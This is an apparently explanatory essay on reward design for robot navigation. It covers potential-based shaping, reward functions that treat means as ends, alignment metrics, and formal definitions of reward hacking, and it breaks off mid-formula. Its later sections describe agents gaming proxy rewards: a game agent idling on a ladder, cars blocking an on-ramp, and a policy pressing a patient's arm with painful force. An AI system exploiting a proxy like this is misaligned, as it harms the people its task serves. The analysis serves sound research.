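Adding a constant c to the potential of every state except the endings moves the lump without removing it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* shows that each ordinary step then earns c(1 − γ) less and the last step earns c less. With c = 5 in the example, the crash at 4 m earns −1 instead of +4, but the step that reaches the desk earns −4 instead of +1. The reward for arriving has to offset that −4 before it can encourage the robot to reach the desk.

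Time limits raise the same issue. Grześ counts the state in which time runs out as an ending, so its potential must be zero too. Otherwise, the return contains an extra term, γᵀΦ(s_T), that depends on where the robot was when time ran out. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* uses a limit of 324 steps, at which this term is at most 4% of the largest potential if γ is 0.99, but can reach 72% if γ is 0.999. Many algorithms instead treat a time-out as an interruption and add the estimated value of the last state, as if the trip had continued. With these algorithms, the engineer should keep that state's ordinary potential, because the return still counts rewards expected after the time-out.

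### Potentials that change or depend on the past

A potential can be inaccurate and still leave the optimal policies unchanged, which makes potential-based shaping attractive for learned progress scores. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the optimal policies also stay the same when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this proof and takes its potentials from a pretrained model.

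The potentials must still cancel, so the robot must gain the same potential on entering a state as it loses on leaving it. Suppose a network scores a spot in the lobby at 3 when the robot arrives, an update lowers the score to 2, and the program uses the new score when the robot leaves. A difference of 1 then stays in the return, and if updates tend to produce such differences in particular places, the robot may learn to go there. The program can avoid this by storing the score from the robot's arrival and using it again when the robot leaves.

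A potential can also depend on the past if the state includes the relevant history. *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (2025) bases its potential on the closest the robot has come to the goal so far, and adds that distance to the state. In the simplest version, with Φ equal to minus this record distance and no discounting, the robot earns one point for each metre by which it beats its record and loses nothing for moving away. The bicycle's reward was very similar, but here a robot shuttling between 5 m and 4 m from the goal earns the point only once, and the total shaping reward can never exceed the starting distance. If the record distance is not an input to the policy, two situations with identical inputs will earn different rewards, and the theorem no longer covers the learned policy.

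### When shaping slows learning

Even if the optimum is unchanged, the robot may take a long time to find it. Suppose the delivery robot has driven into a U-shaped alcove, with the desk 4 m away on the other side of the back wall. To get out, it must reverse 3 m, until it is 7 m from the desk in a straight line, and then drive round the outside. If Φ is minus the straight-line distance, the three metres in reverse earn −0.95, −0.94 and −0.93, while pressing against the wall earns 0.04 per step. The robot would recover the loss on the way round to the desk, but it can't learn that until it has made the trip, or enough of it for the value estimates to change. Random exploration seldom makes the robot reverse 3 m without a break.

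Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains this behaviour. A learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with its action values set according to the potential. In the alcove, the robot in effect starts training with the estimate that the back wall is a better place than the opening. The robot has to correct that estimate through experience, which on real hardware takes hours and scrapes its paint.

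The equivalence also implies that if Φ equalled the optimal value function V*, the learner would start with the correct values and could choose the best action by looking one step ahead, without any training. Ng and colleagues therefore used estimates of V* as their potentials. In one grid world, where a move succeeded 80% of the time and each step gave a reward of −1, the potential was −d/0.8, where d was the number of moves to the goal.

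For navigation, the length of the shortest drivable path is usually a better basis for dense feedback than straight-line distance. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* analyses both. With path length, every metre out of the alcove earns a positive reward, but the robot needs a map and a planner while it trains, and the map has to show the wet floor and any chairs that people have moved. The car in *FastRLAP* learned with straight-line distance, though it also had a demonstration lap to learn from.

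*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two ways of shaping rewards for humanoid walking. Ordinary shaping rewards the robot for how good its current posture is, while potential-based shaping rewards improvement. The paper describes earlier work in which a two-legged robot learned faster with potential-based rewards, but notes that this gain, too, depended strongly on the quality of the reference movements the rewards were based on.

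### Preserving the wrong task

Shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. In the earlier example of −1 per step with no collision penalty, a quick crash scored −20 and a safe arrival −300. If the robot starts 30 m from the desk and Φ is minus the distance to it, shaping without discounting raises both scores by 30, to 10 and −270. The crash still scores 280 points more, and shaping may even help the robot discover this sooner.

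For the same reason, the operator can't use a potential to add a preference about how the robot behaves. Suppose the operator wants the robot to keep away from people and gives states close to a visitor a low potential. The robot loses reward as it approaches the visitor and, apart from the effect of discounting, gets it back as it drives off. The term cancels over the whole trip, so the optimal policy passes as close to the visitor as it would have without the term. A penalty for closeness has to go into the original reward, where it applies at every step, though the potential can still include hints about how to get to the desk.

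### Means and ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) argues that reward functions often reward instrumental goals, which people want only as a means to something else, as if they were terminal goals, which people want for their own sake. Engineers who write rewards by hand often do this deliberately to speed up learning. The paper presents a small model in which this leads to the worst possible result, even though one might expect it merely to draw the robot through the stages a person would go through.

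The model has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, the reward is 0 and "move" reaches the instrumental goal only with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1 per step and "move" leads to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M. The system then returns to the common state. The measure of a policy is its average reward per step, without discounting. The best policy always moves and averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, averaging −1.

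With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the common state lasts 100 steps on average, and the best policy earns about 0.97 per step. If an engineer changes the instrumental goal's reward from −1 to 5 to encourage the learner, staying there scores 5 per step on the new reward, while always moving scores about 1.03. Training on the new reward therefore leads to the policy the operator would rank last.

Their theorem covers a whole family of such errors. They say that a proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to the degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

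(1 − β)r + βV*

where V* measures how much better than average the future looks from each state. For any fixed β above zero, however small, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of a little over 2% is sufficient.

According to Marklund and colleagues, two properties make an environment prone to this failure. First, the system can't visit the high-reward states often. Second, some states that lead to high reward can be occupied indefinitely, although their own reward is well below average. Delivery work can have both properties. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1,000 for each delivery, then spends ten minutes charging and loading at the far end of the corridor. Including the driving, a full cycle takes 6,600 steps, so steady work yields about 0.15 per step. If the operator added a bonus of 0.2 for every step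 within 2 m of the desk as encouragement, the robot would collect more reward by standing beside the desk forever with the parcel still on board.

A time limit on each trip or a much smaller bonus would spoil that strategy. The paper's guarantee of harm applies only to the three-state model. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work and concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real rewards. They ran no experiments of their own, and their clearest practical example is an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely because completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward.

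Sutton and Barto's textbook advises keeping knowledge about how to reach a goal out of the reward altogether. Potential-based shaping is a less drastic remedy. In the three-state model, adding V* as a reward makes staying at the instrumental goal the best policy. Using V* as a potential avoids this, because the learner earns about 97 points for reaching the instrumental goal, nothing for staying there and about 2 for moving on, then loses all 99 when it returns to the common state. Its long-run average is therefore the same as under the original reward, and staying put still averages −1.

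## Alignment with what the operator wants

Potential-based shaping preserves a reward function's ranking of behaviours, but the operator may rank them differently. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) define alignment as the extent to which a reward function preserves human preferences. They judge a reward function together with its discount factor, because changing either can change which behaviour earns the higher return.

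Of two trips from the same starting point, the one with the higher return ranks higher. A policy doesn't produce the same trip every time, so its rank depends on its expected return, which is the average return over its possible trips, weighted by their probabilities. The operator therefore has to rank risks as well, for example by deciding whether a robot that always takes 40 seconds is better than one that usually takes 30 but hits a visitor once in a thousand trips.

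How often a reward is given does not determine whether it is aligned with what the operator wants. If the operator cares only about safe arrivals, an undiscounted reward of 1 for each safe arrival and 0 at every other step is sparse but perfectly aligned. The bicycle experiment's reward for riding towards the goal was dense but misaligned, because riding in circles scored higher than arriving.

A high success rate doesn't prove that the reward is aligned either. Training may never reach the behaviours that the reward ranks wrongly, or the success rate may leave out something the operator cares about, such as how close the robot came to people. A robot trained with an aligned reward can also fail to reach its goal if exploration never finds it.

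### Measuring agreement between rankings

Muslimani and colleagues measure alignment with a statistic they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trips, or compares some of the possible pairs, and a program ranks the same trips by return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

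P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

In their example, a car can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing, which has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The gamble therefore scores higher than staying parked, although most people would rather leave the car parked. The ranking by return and the ranking by human preference agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. If a crash scored below −90, the gamble would rank below staying parked and the coefficient would rise to 1. The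 three certain outcomes are in the right order with either crash penalty, so only a comparison that involves risk shows that −50 is too small a penalty.

The next table applies the coefficient to four trips by the delivery robot, without discounting. The first reward function gives −1 per step, and the second also subtracts 1,000 for each contact with a person.

| Trip | Operator's rank | −1 per step | With contact penalty |
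|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 30 s, touches nobody | 1 | −300 | −300 |
| Arrives in 40 s, touches nobody | 2 | −400 | −400 |
| Arrives in 30 s, brushes a visitor | 3 | −300 | −1,300 |
| Hits a visitor after 2 s, trip ends | 4 | −20 | −1,020 |
| **Coefficient** | | **−0.55** | **0.67** |

Under the first reward, one pair is in the right order, four are in the wrong order and one ties, which gives (1 − 4)/√(6 × 5) ≈ −0.55. With the contact penalty, every pair is in the right order except the last two trips. The coefficient is again 0.67, but this mistake is less serious than the one in the driving example because the operator would reject both trips anyway and the best trip still scores highest. The coefficient gives every misranked pair the same weight, so a designer also has to check which pairs are misranked.

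Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the trips in each pair start from the same place or the same distribution of places, but otherwise it can. Suppose one trip starts 30 m from the desk and scores −300, while another starts 5 m away but is slow and scores −280. If the potential is minus the distance to the desk, shaping without discounting raises the first score to −270 and the second to −275, which reverses their order. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the coefficient unchanged, but their proof covers trips that never end. When trips differ in length, adding a constant at every step can change it. For example, adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step would make the slowest trip score highest.

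The result also depends on which trips the person ranks. If none of them crosses a wet floor, the coefficient can't show that the reward leaves out wet floors. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trips that differ visibly in behaviour, and took theirs from partly trained agents that had learned from different rewards. In their test environment, a grid of 16 squares, coefficients from 12 trips correlated highly with coefficients from 1,200. A busy lobby would probably need more than 12 trips.

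In the Hungry-Thirsty grid, food and water lie in the corners, and the agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a probability of 10% per step. In a study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners each received a ranking of 12 trips, supposedly from a domain expert, and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the selected reward performed better than agents trained on the other.

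Participants who saw only the reward functions chose successfully 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient and 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. The 41% improvement in the paper's headline is therefore a relative increase, not a gain of 41 percentage points. Reported workload, on a scale of 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the plot added. Participants also decided faster, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trips.

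The "expert" was the task metric (the number of steps without hunger), which also determined whether a choice was successful. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking behind it is correct. It doesn't test whether real operators give consistent rankings, and the participants chose between existing rewards instead of writing their own.

### One number for several wishes

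Navigation is hard to score because the reward has to combine speed, contact, personal space, right of way and terrain in one number. Adding them up fixes how much of one offsets another. With −1 per step and −1,000 per contact, one contact lowers the total as much as 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of delay. A route that saves ten seconds but raises the chance of touching someone by 10 percentage points then has the same expected reward as the slower route.

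Suppose the operator would accept at most one additional contact in 10,000 trips to save those ten seconds. The penalty for a contact would have to be 1,000,000 points. Standing still for an hour loses only 36,000 points, so it scores higher than setting off if the risk of contact is above about 3.6%. An untrained robot in a busy lobby could easily exceed that risk, and it might learn to stay where it is before it learns to steer. A penalty that matches what the operator wants from the finished robot can therefore make early practice nearly useless.

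The other wishes are harder to measure. Distance alone is a poor measure of personal space, because passing within half a metre of somebody walking the other way may be fine, while stopping half a metre behind somebody at the desk is unpleasant. Right of way depends on who reached the doorway first and which way each was heading. Terrain is hard to score because the laser scanner cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, and crossing a wet floor may be worse when the robot is carrying soup than when it is carrying letters.

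Acceptable behaviour also varies with place and person. Staff who meet the robot every day may expect it to keep moving, while a hospital visitor on crutches may want it to stop well before it reaches them. A reward that sums terms with fixed weights scores the same behaviour equally in both situations, unless the designer adds terms that distinguish them and the robot can sense the difference.

### The prices in a published reward

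*From Seeing to Experiencing* publishes its rewards, 2,000 for arriving and −200 for colliding, and its discount factor, 0.99, so an outsider can work out the trade-offs they imply. Knox and colleagues' *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023) checks such trade-offs by finding the crash risk at which two options score the same and judging whether a sensible operator would accept that risk. Muslimani and colleagues report that this survey found shaping to be common in reinforcement learning for driving, where careless design can introduce unintended biases.

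First, compare a risky trip with never arriving, and count never arriving as 0. If the trip ends in a crash with probability p and in an arrival otherwise, both at about the same step, its expected reward is proportional to

2,000(1 − p) − 200p

This is positive whenever p is below 10/11, or about 91%. A robot that crashed nine times out of ten would still score higher than one that stayed put.

Staying put is an extreme alternative, so now suppose the robot can take a certainly safe detour that is k steps longer. The detour earns 2,000γᵏ, measured from the moment when the direct route would have ended. The direct route scores higher as long as

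p < (10/11)(1 − γᵏ)

With γ = 0.99 and k = 60, γᵏ is 0.547 and the limit is about 41%. The delivery robot takes ten steps a second, so 60 steps take six seconds. A robot that maximizes this reward would therefore accept a 40% chance of a crash to avoid a six-second detour. The table also shows the limits for a longer horizon and for a collision penalty a hundred times as large.

| Extra steps for the safe detour | Published values | γ = 0.999 | Collision penalty of 20,000 |
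|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 60 | 41% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 300 | 86% | 24% | 8.6% |

Changing only the discount factor lowers the tolerated risk for the 60-step detour from 41% to 5.3%. To lower the risk to 1% by changing only the penalty, the designer would have to raise it to roughly 89,000.

These figures assume that a crash happens when the robot would otherwise have arrived. An earlier crash carries a larger penalty because it is discounted less. On a trip of 300 steps, the arrival reward is worth 98 at the start, while the penalty for a crash at step 10 is worth 181. The highest crash risk at which attempting the trip still scores better than never arriving then falls from 91% to 35%.

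The calculation also leaves out the smaller terms. At every step the robot receives 1 − tanh(d/σ) twice, once with σ = 10 and once with σ = 2, where d is the distance to the goal. If both have a weight of 1, a robot that waits forever 10 m from the goal collects about 24 points instead of 0. For a trip of 100 steps, this lowers the 91% limit to about 88%, ignoring the rewards these terms give along the way. *From Seeing to Experiencing* describes a further small term that encourages the robot to drive towards the goal. The printed formula gives 0.9 for heading straight towards a goal 10 m away and 1.1 for heading straight away from it, which is probably a misprint.

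The penalty for closeness to obstacles is 0.001 divided by the distance to the centre of the nearest obstacle, capped at 0.02 per step. A robot that received the maximum penalty on every step of a 100-step trip would lose less than 1.3 points after discounting, whereas it would lose more than 7 by arriving one step later. The penalty can decide between two equally long routes, but it is too small to make the robot take an extra step to give somebody more room.

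Because the penalty for leaving the walkable area is only 10 points, a robot that is about to hit something scores 190 points more by swerving off the pavement than by colliding. That may suit an operator if the pavement borders a lawn, but not if it borders a busy road.

Training on this reward improved the robot despite these trade-offs. The policies learned in simulation and controlled real robots without further training. In real tests, reinforcement learning raised the wheeled robot's success rate from 32% to 51% and reduced its collisions from 0.78 to 0.60 per trip. The reward ranks a collision below an arrival, so a policy that often collides for no benefit can improve a great deal before the trade-off between time and safety matters. *From Seeing to Experiencing* attributes remaining collisions to poor three-dimensional perception. Its simulated benchmark also counts a trip with up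 to two collisions as a success, which would not satisfy an operator who wants the robot to touch nobody.

### Turning social rules into reward

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, trained a navigation model to follow social rules. One part of the model is a vision-language model, which interprets the scene. The other part produces a short path as a series of points. The model first learned from videos, simulated trips and recordings of real robots, and then trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated city. The reward for this last stage has four terms, each computed for a predicted path and mostly by comparison with an expert's path:

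- **Social compliance:** the path keeps at least as much distance from ground where walking is impossible or unacceptable.
- **Similarity:** the path stays near the expert's and points in similar directions.
- **Smoothness:** the steps along the path have similar lengths.
- **Efficiency:** the path makes at least as much progress.

The social term starts from a map that divides the ground into socially walkable and non-walkable areas. Pavements, crossings and plazas count as walkable, while traffic lanes, cycle lanes, lawns and flower beds do not. The program measures the distance from each point on the path to the nearest non-walkable area, takes the average d, and compares it with the expert's average d*:

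social reward = 2 / (1 + e^(−(d − d*)/0.5))

A path with the same average distance as the expert's earns a reward of 1. If distances are in metres, an average half a metre greater earns about 1.46, and an average half a metre smaller earns about 0.54. No path can earn more than 2, which stops the robot from gaining ever more reward by seeking out empty spaces.

Averaging the distance to the nearest lawn is flawed because it can favor a path that reaches a lawn's edge. Suppose a path has five points, four of them 2 m from the nearest lawn and one at its edge. The average is 1.6 m, so this path earns more reward than one that stays 1.5 m away throughout. A term based on the smallest distance would reverse the ranking.

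Guo and colleagues tested the social term by training once without it. The table shows that run alongside their results before reinforcement learning. Compliance is the share of the robot's path that was on socially walkable ground, with failed trips counted as 0.

| Training | Success rate | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| Plus reinforcement learning without the social term | 84.7% | 61.4% |
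| Plus reinforcement learning with all four terms | 86.1% | 82.5% |

The model had learned fairly compliant behaviour from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning without the social term undid much of it. The success rate hardly changed, so an operator who watched only that number would have missed the loss of compliance. Adjusting for the fact that failed trips count as 0, the robot's successful trips had about 72% of their distance on walkable ground without the social term and about 96% with it.

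In another run, Guo and colleagues kept the social term but left out the training data on walkable areas and social reasoning. Reinforcement learning then lowered compliance from 69.8% to 68.1%. A well-chosen reward term evidently helps little if the policy hasn't learned to recognise what the term refers to.

All these compliance figures come from simulation. On a real four-legged robot, the model completed 51 of 60 trips at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall, but the reported results cover only success, not compliance. The simulated benchmark, like the one in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, counts a trip as successful even with up to two collisions.

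"Social" also has a narrow meaning here. None of the four reward terms refers to people, so the reward does not penalize the robot for cutting across somebody's path or startling them. Under the guidelines for marking walkable ground, every indoor area without an obstacle counts as walkable. In the delivery robot's lobby, the social term would therefore only encourage the robot to keep away from furniture and walls. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the reward relies on hand-written rules and name context-dependent human conventions as a direction for future work.

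### How designers choose a reward

Engineers usually arrive at a reward function by trial and error. They write one, train a policy, look at how it behaves, and adjust the terms. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using computational experiments and observations of experts at work. Both showed that designers can overfit a reward function to a particular learning algorithm. The experiments showed that they can also overfit it to the algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate.

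An overfitted reward works well in the setting where the designer tuned it but may work badly elsewhere. This matters on a physical robot because engineers often change the algorithm to save robot time. If a reward ranks a risky shortcut too highly, the flaw may go unnoticed until a better algorithm explores enough to find the shortcut.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each state and action separately, by how good it is compared with others. Scores that seem sensible individually can reward the wrong task when they are added up over a whole trip. For instance, a designer might give the delivery robot 1 for being at the desk, 0.5 for moving through the lobby and 0.1 for moving through the corridor. The desk rightly scores highest, but arriving ends the trip, so the robot collects the 1 only once, while a minute of driving around the lobby earns 300. Comparing whole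 trips would expose the mistake immediately. Some of the rewards that practitioners had to choose between in the Hungry-Thirsty study had this kind of fault.

Language models can now take over much of the trial and error in reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots and tests 30 variations in how they work. In a typical loop, a language model writes several reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the reward function that produced the most successful policy. In one round with a method called Eureka, the model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button with a robot arm. After a million training steps each, the best policy succeeded in 89% of its attempts and the worst in none.

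That one round used eight million steps. At ten steps a second, it would take a physical robot more than nine days of continuous operation, so for now such searches belong in a simulator. Most of the 30 variations made no clear difference. The four that clearly helped were simple, such as keeping the highest-scoring policy from training and giving the language model a summary of the results.

A larger search helps only if it selects for the right behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checks this by comparing benchmark scores with two people's ratings of videos of the trained policies. Ratings of whether the robot had completed the task had a correlation of 0.78 with the scores on a set of arm tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks that involve helping a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, a hand-written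 reward supplied with each task, and the raters found all nine unnatural. One policy that scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The raters agreed much better on whether a task was complete (a correlation of 0.83) than on whether the robot had done it naturally (0.54). The exact correlations mean little because there were only two raters, both of whom worked on the paper, but the force was measured and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For the delivery robot, completing the task means reaching the desk, and much of what the operator wants is about how it gets there. A search that selects rewards by how often the robot arrives would not select for that.

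Another approach is to ask the operator about trade-offs directly, before the robot moves. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), two language models, one playing the operator and the other a facilitator, converse and write a short list of measurable features. A program then generates pairs of imaginary trips, describes each trip by its feature totals, and asks which is better. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights that fit the answers.

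Suppose the delivery robot's features are trip duration and closeness, the time it spends within a metre of somebody. The operator prefers a 45-second trip with no closeness to a 30-second trip with 8 seconds of it. The penalty for one second of closeness must then be greater than the penalty for 15/8 ≈ 1.9 seconds of delay. If the operator also prefers a 30-second trip with 2 seconds of closeness to the 45-second trip, it must be less than the penalty for 15/2 = 7.5 seconds of delay. The next question compares two trips whose ranking varies most across the remaining possible penalties. Two answers narrow the range considerably because this version of the method assumes that answers are consistent. A second version allows for noise.

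Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues evaluated the method on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and simulated highway driving. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare each learned reward with a known correct one on 500 simulated trajectories. They report better alignment than when a language model writes the reward directly. That model often did no better with an extremely detailed description than with none. Their method matched or outperformed methods that collect real trajectories for comparison. The answers came from the correct reward function or from a language model, so we don't yet know how well people would judge trajectories that exist only as a list of numbers. Some of those trajectories may also be physically impossible, and the method can't assign a weight to a feature that nobody listed.

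### Changing the weights during training

Reward weights that suit a robot early in training may not suit it later. *Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a collision penalty can teach caution at first but later keep the robot unnecessarily far from every obstacle. The method splits the reward into a primary part, such as 20 points for reaching the target, and auxiliary terms for things like progress, collisions and safe distance. A second learning algorithm, called the teacher, sets a weight between 0 and 1 for each auxiliary term. It observes the recent weights and results, and earns reward when the robot earns more of the primary reward.

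In simulated navigation through narrow spaces, the success rate was 82.7% with the teacher and 80.3% with fixed weights chosen by experts, a difference only slightly larger than the reported standard deviation of about two points. The effect was much larger for a simulated off-road vehicle, where success rose from 34% with expert weights to 77% with the teacher. Random weights did worse than expert weights on both tasks, so changing the weights was not enough by itself.

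The physical test ran the off-road policies on a one-tenth-scale car driving over rocks. The policy trained with the teacher succeeded in all five trials, the policy with expert weights in two, and the policy with random weights in one. If the first two policies were equally reliable, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur by chance about one time in six, according to Fisher's exact test. A policy with a true success rate of only 55% would succeed in all five trials about one time in 20. The result fits the simulations but adds little evidence, and it doesn't cover navigation among people. The teacher had adjusted the weights in simulation, so the test doesn't show whether it could do so on a real robot in an acceptable amount of time.

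The method also depends on which goals the designer puts in the primary reward. During off-road training, the teacher first raised the weight on the tilt penalty from 0.47 to 0.55 and then lowered it to 0.42, while increasing the weight on speed. The finished policy reached the goal far more often in simulation, but the vehicle pitched forwards and backwards by 6.1° on average, compared with 5.3° under expert weights. That is a good trade if tilting matters only because it can stop the vehicle from arriving. In the navigation task, the collision penalty is also an auxiliary term, so the teacher can reduce it whenever that produces more arrivals. An operator who wants the delivery robot to avoid touching anyone would have to move that penalty into the primary reward, where the teacher can't change it.

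## Resistance to gaming

A reward function can correctly rank every trip the operator has checked and still fail once a robot trains on it, because the learning algorithm tries far more behaviours than the operator checks. Suppose a reward function scores 999 in every 1,000 behaviours correctly and the remaining one far too high. A random sample of 12 trips has about a 1% chance of containing one of these mistakes. A training run that tries 10,000 different behaviours will come across about ten, and the algorithm will move the policy towards them because they score well.

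### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a formal definition of gaming. It compares the proxy reward, which the robot trains on, with a true reward that scores policies exactly as the operator would. The pair is hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the expected return J under one reward and lowers it under the other:

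J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The table applies this to three hypothetical policies for the delivery robot. The careful detour takes 40 seconds and touches nobody, while pushing through the people in the lobby takes 30 seconds. Proxy A gives a reward of 10 for arriving and subtracts 0.1 for each second of driving. Proxy B gives 10 for arriving without touching anyone and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Operator's value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
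|---|---|---|---|
| Careful detour | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushing through people | −20 | 7 | 0 |

Proxy A is hackable because switching from the detour to pushing through raises the proxy return from 6 to 7 but lowers the operator's value from 10 to −20.

Proxy B is unhackable if these three policies are the only ones available. It scores pushing through and staying parked equally even though the operator finds pushing through much worse, but the definition allows ties. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can choose between policies at random. A robot that takes the detour on half its trips and pushes through on the other half averages 5 under proxy B and −5 by the operator's values. Compared with staying parked, this raises the proxy return and makes the operator worse off. The same is true of any mixture of these two policies that takes the detour on some trips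 but fewer than two-thirds. A half-trained policy may well behave like such a mixture, arriving safely on some trips and hitting somebody on others.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy reward has the same weakness as proxy B. Their theorem covers all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, in any environment with a finite number of states and actions. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The second kind of reward is useless for training, so a useful proxy must reproduce the operator's ranking exactly. The paper's abstract mentions only the case of equal returns, and some summaries also leave out the case of identical rankings.

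This is because a policy's expected return is linear in the expected number of times each combination of state and action occurs, with later occurrences counted for less. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for its combination. If the counts are the coordinates of a point, all policies with the same return lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for higher returns are parallel to it and lie further in one fixed direction.

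With only two counts, these surfaces are straight lines on a graph. Suppose the operator dislikes a second of brushing past people ten times as much as a second of delay, but the proxy penalises it only twice as much. A policy change that adds one second of brushing past people and saves five seconds of delay raises the proxy return by 3 and lowers the true return by 5. Any saving between two and ten seconds also raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. On the graph, these changes form a wedge between the two rewards' lines of equal return. Raising the proxy's penalty from 2 to 9 narrows the wedge to savings between nine and ten seconds, and only a penalty of exactly 10 closes it.

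A policy that gives every action some probability can shift its counts slightly in any feasible direction by adjusting those probabilities. Some of these shifts will fall inside the wedge. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small shifts in every direction.

### What a limited set of policies allows

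A finite list of policies is a set of separate points, so it is possible that no step from one to another falls in the wedge. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite list containing at least two policies with different counts, there is an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between some policies without copying the true ranking. Proxy B is one such proxy for the original list of three policies.

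Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable across the eight sets of rooms the robot could choose to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. In this example, a proxy can safely leave things out only if together they are worth no more than any single thing it keeps. The delivery robot's operator would probably break this rule by leaving out wet floors, blocked doorways and startled visitors, since together they may well matter more than a few seconds of delay.

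An operator choosing among five tested controllers could use an unhackable proxy that is simpler than the true reward. A neural network's parameters vary continuously, however, and training moves it through policies that nobody has listed. A reward for a robot controlled by such a network can be "non-gameable" only within limits, and the designer has to state which policies the robot can reach, how strongly training will optimize the reward and which environments the claim covers. A speed cap enforced outside the learning algorithm makes the claim easier to defend because it rules out some of the worst policies, however much reward they would earn.

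The theorem doesn't show that training will go wrong, because the definition counts a pair as hackable even if the operator's loss is tiny or training would never find the misranked policies. In the example with a penalty of 9, each additional second of brushing past people leaves the operator worse off by the equivalent of less than one second of delay. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring losses below some threshold or weighting mistakes by how likely training is to reach them. They also write that, with some care, designers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

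### Staying near a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that a reference policy produces. The reference policy represents the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing the proxy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leads to a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

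Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy is a hand-written controller worth 5 to the operator, and both proxies correlate with the operator's values under it. Of the three policies in the table, pushing through scores highest on proxy A but is worth −20, so proxy A is hackable by this definition too. The careful detour scores highest on proxy B and is worth 10, so proxy B is not hackable. Proxy B is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition because of a mixture of policies that might occur only partway through training. On a physical robot, though, hitting people matters even if the robot no longer does it by the end of training.

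One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among simulated human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when the autonomous cars drive much as people do. When the autonomous cars are trained to maximize average speed, however, they block the motorway's on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. People hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation had not been established for that situation.

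The remedy is to penalise the new policy for leaving the situations that the reference policy produces. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

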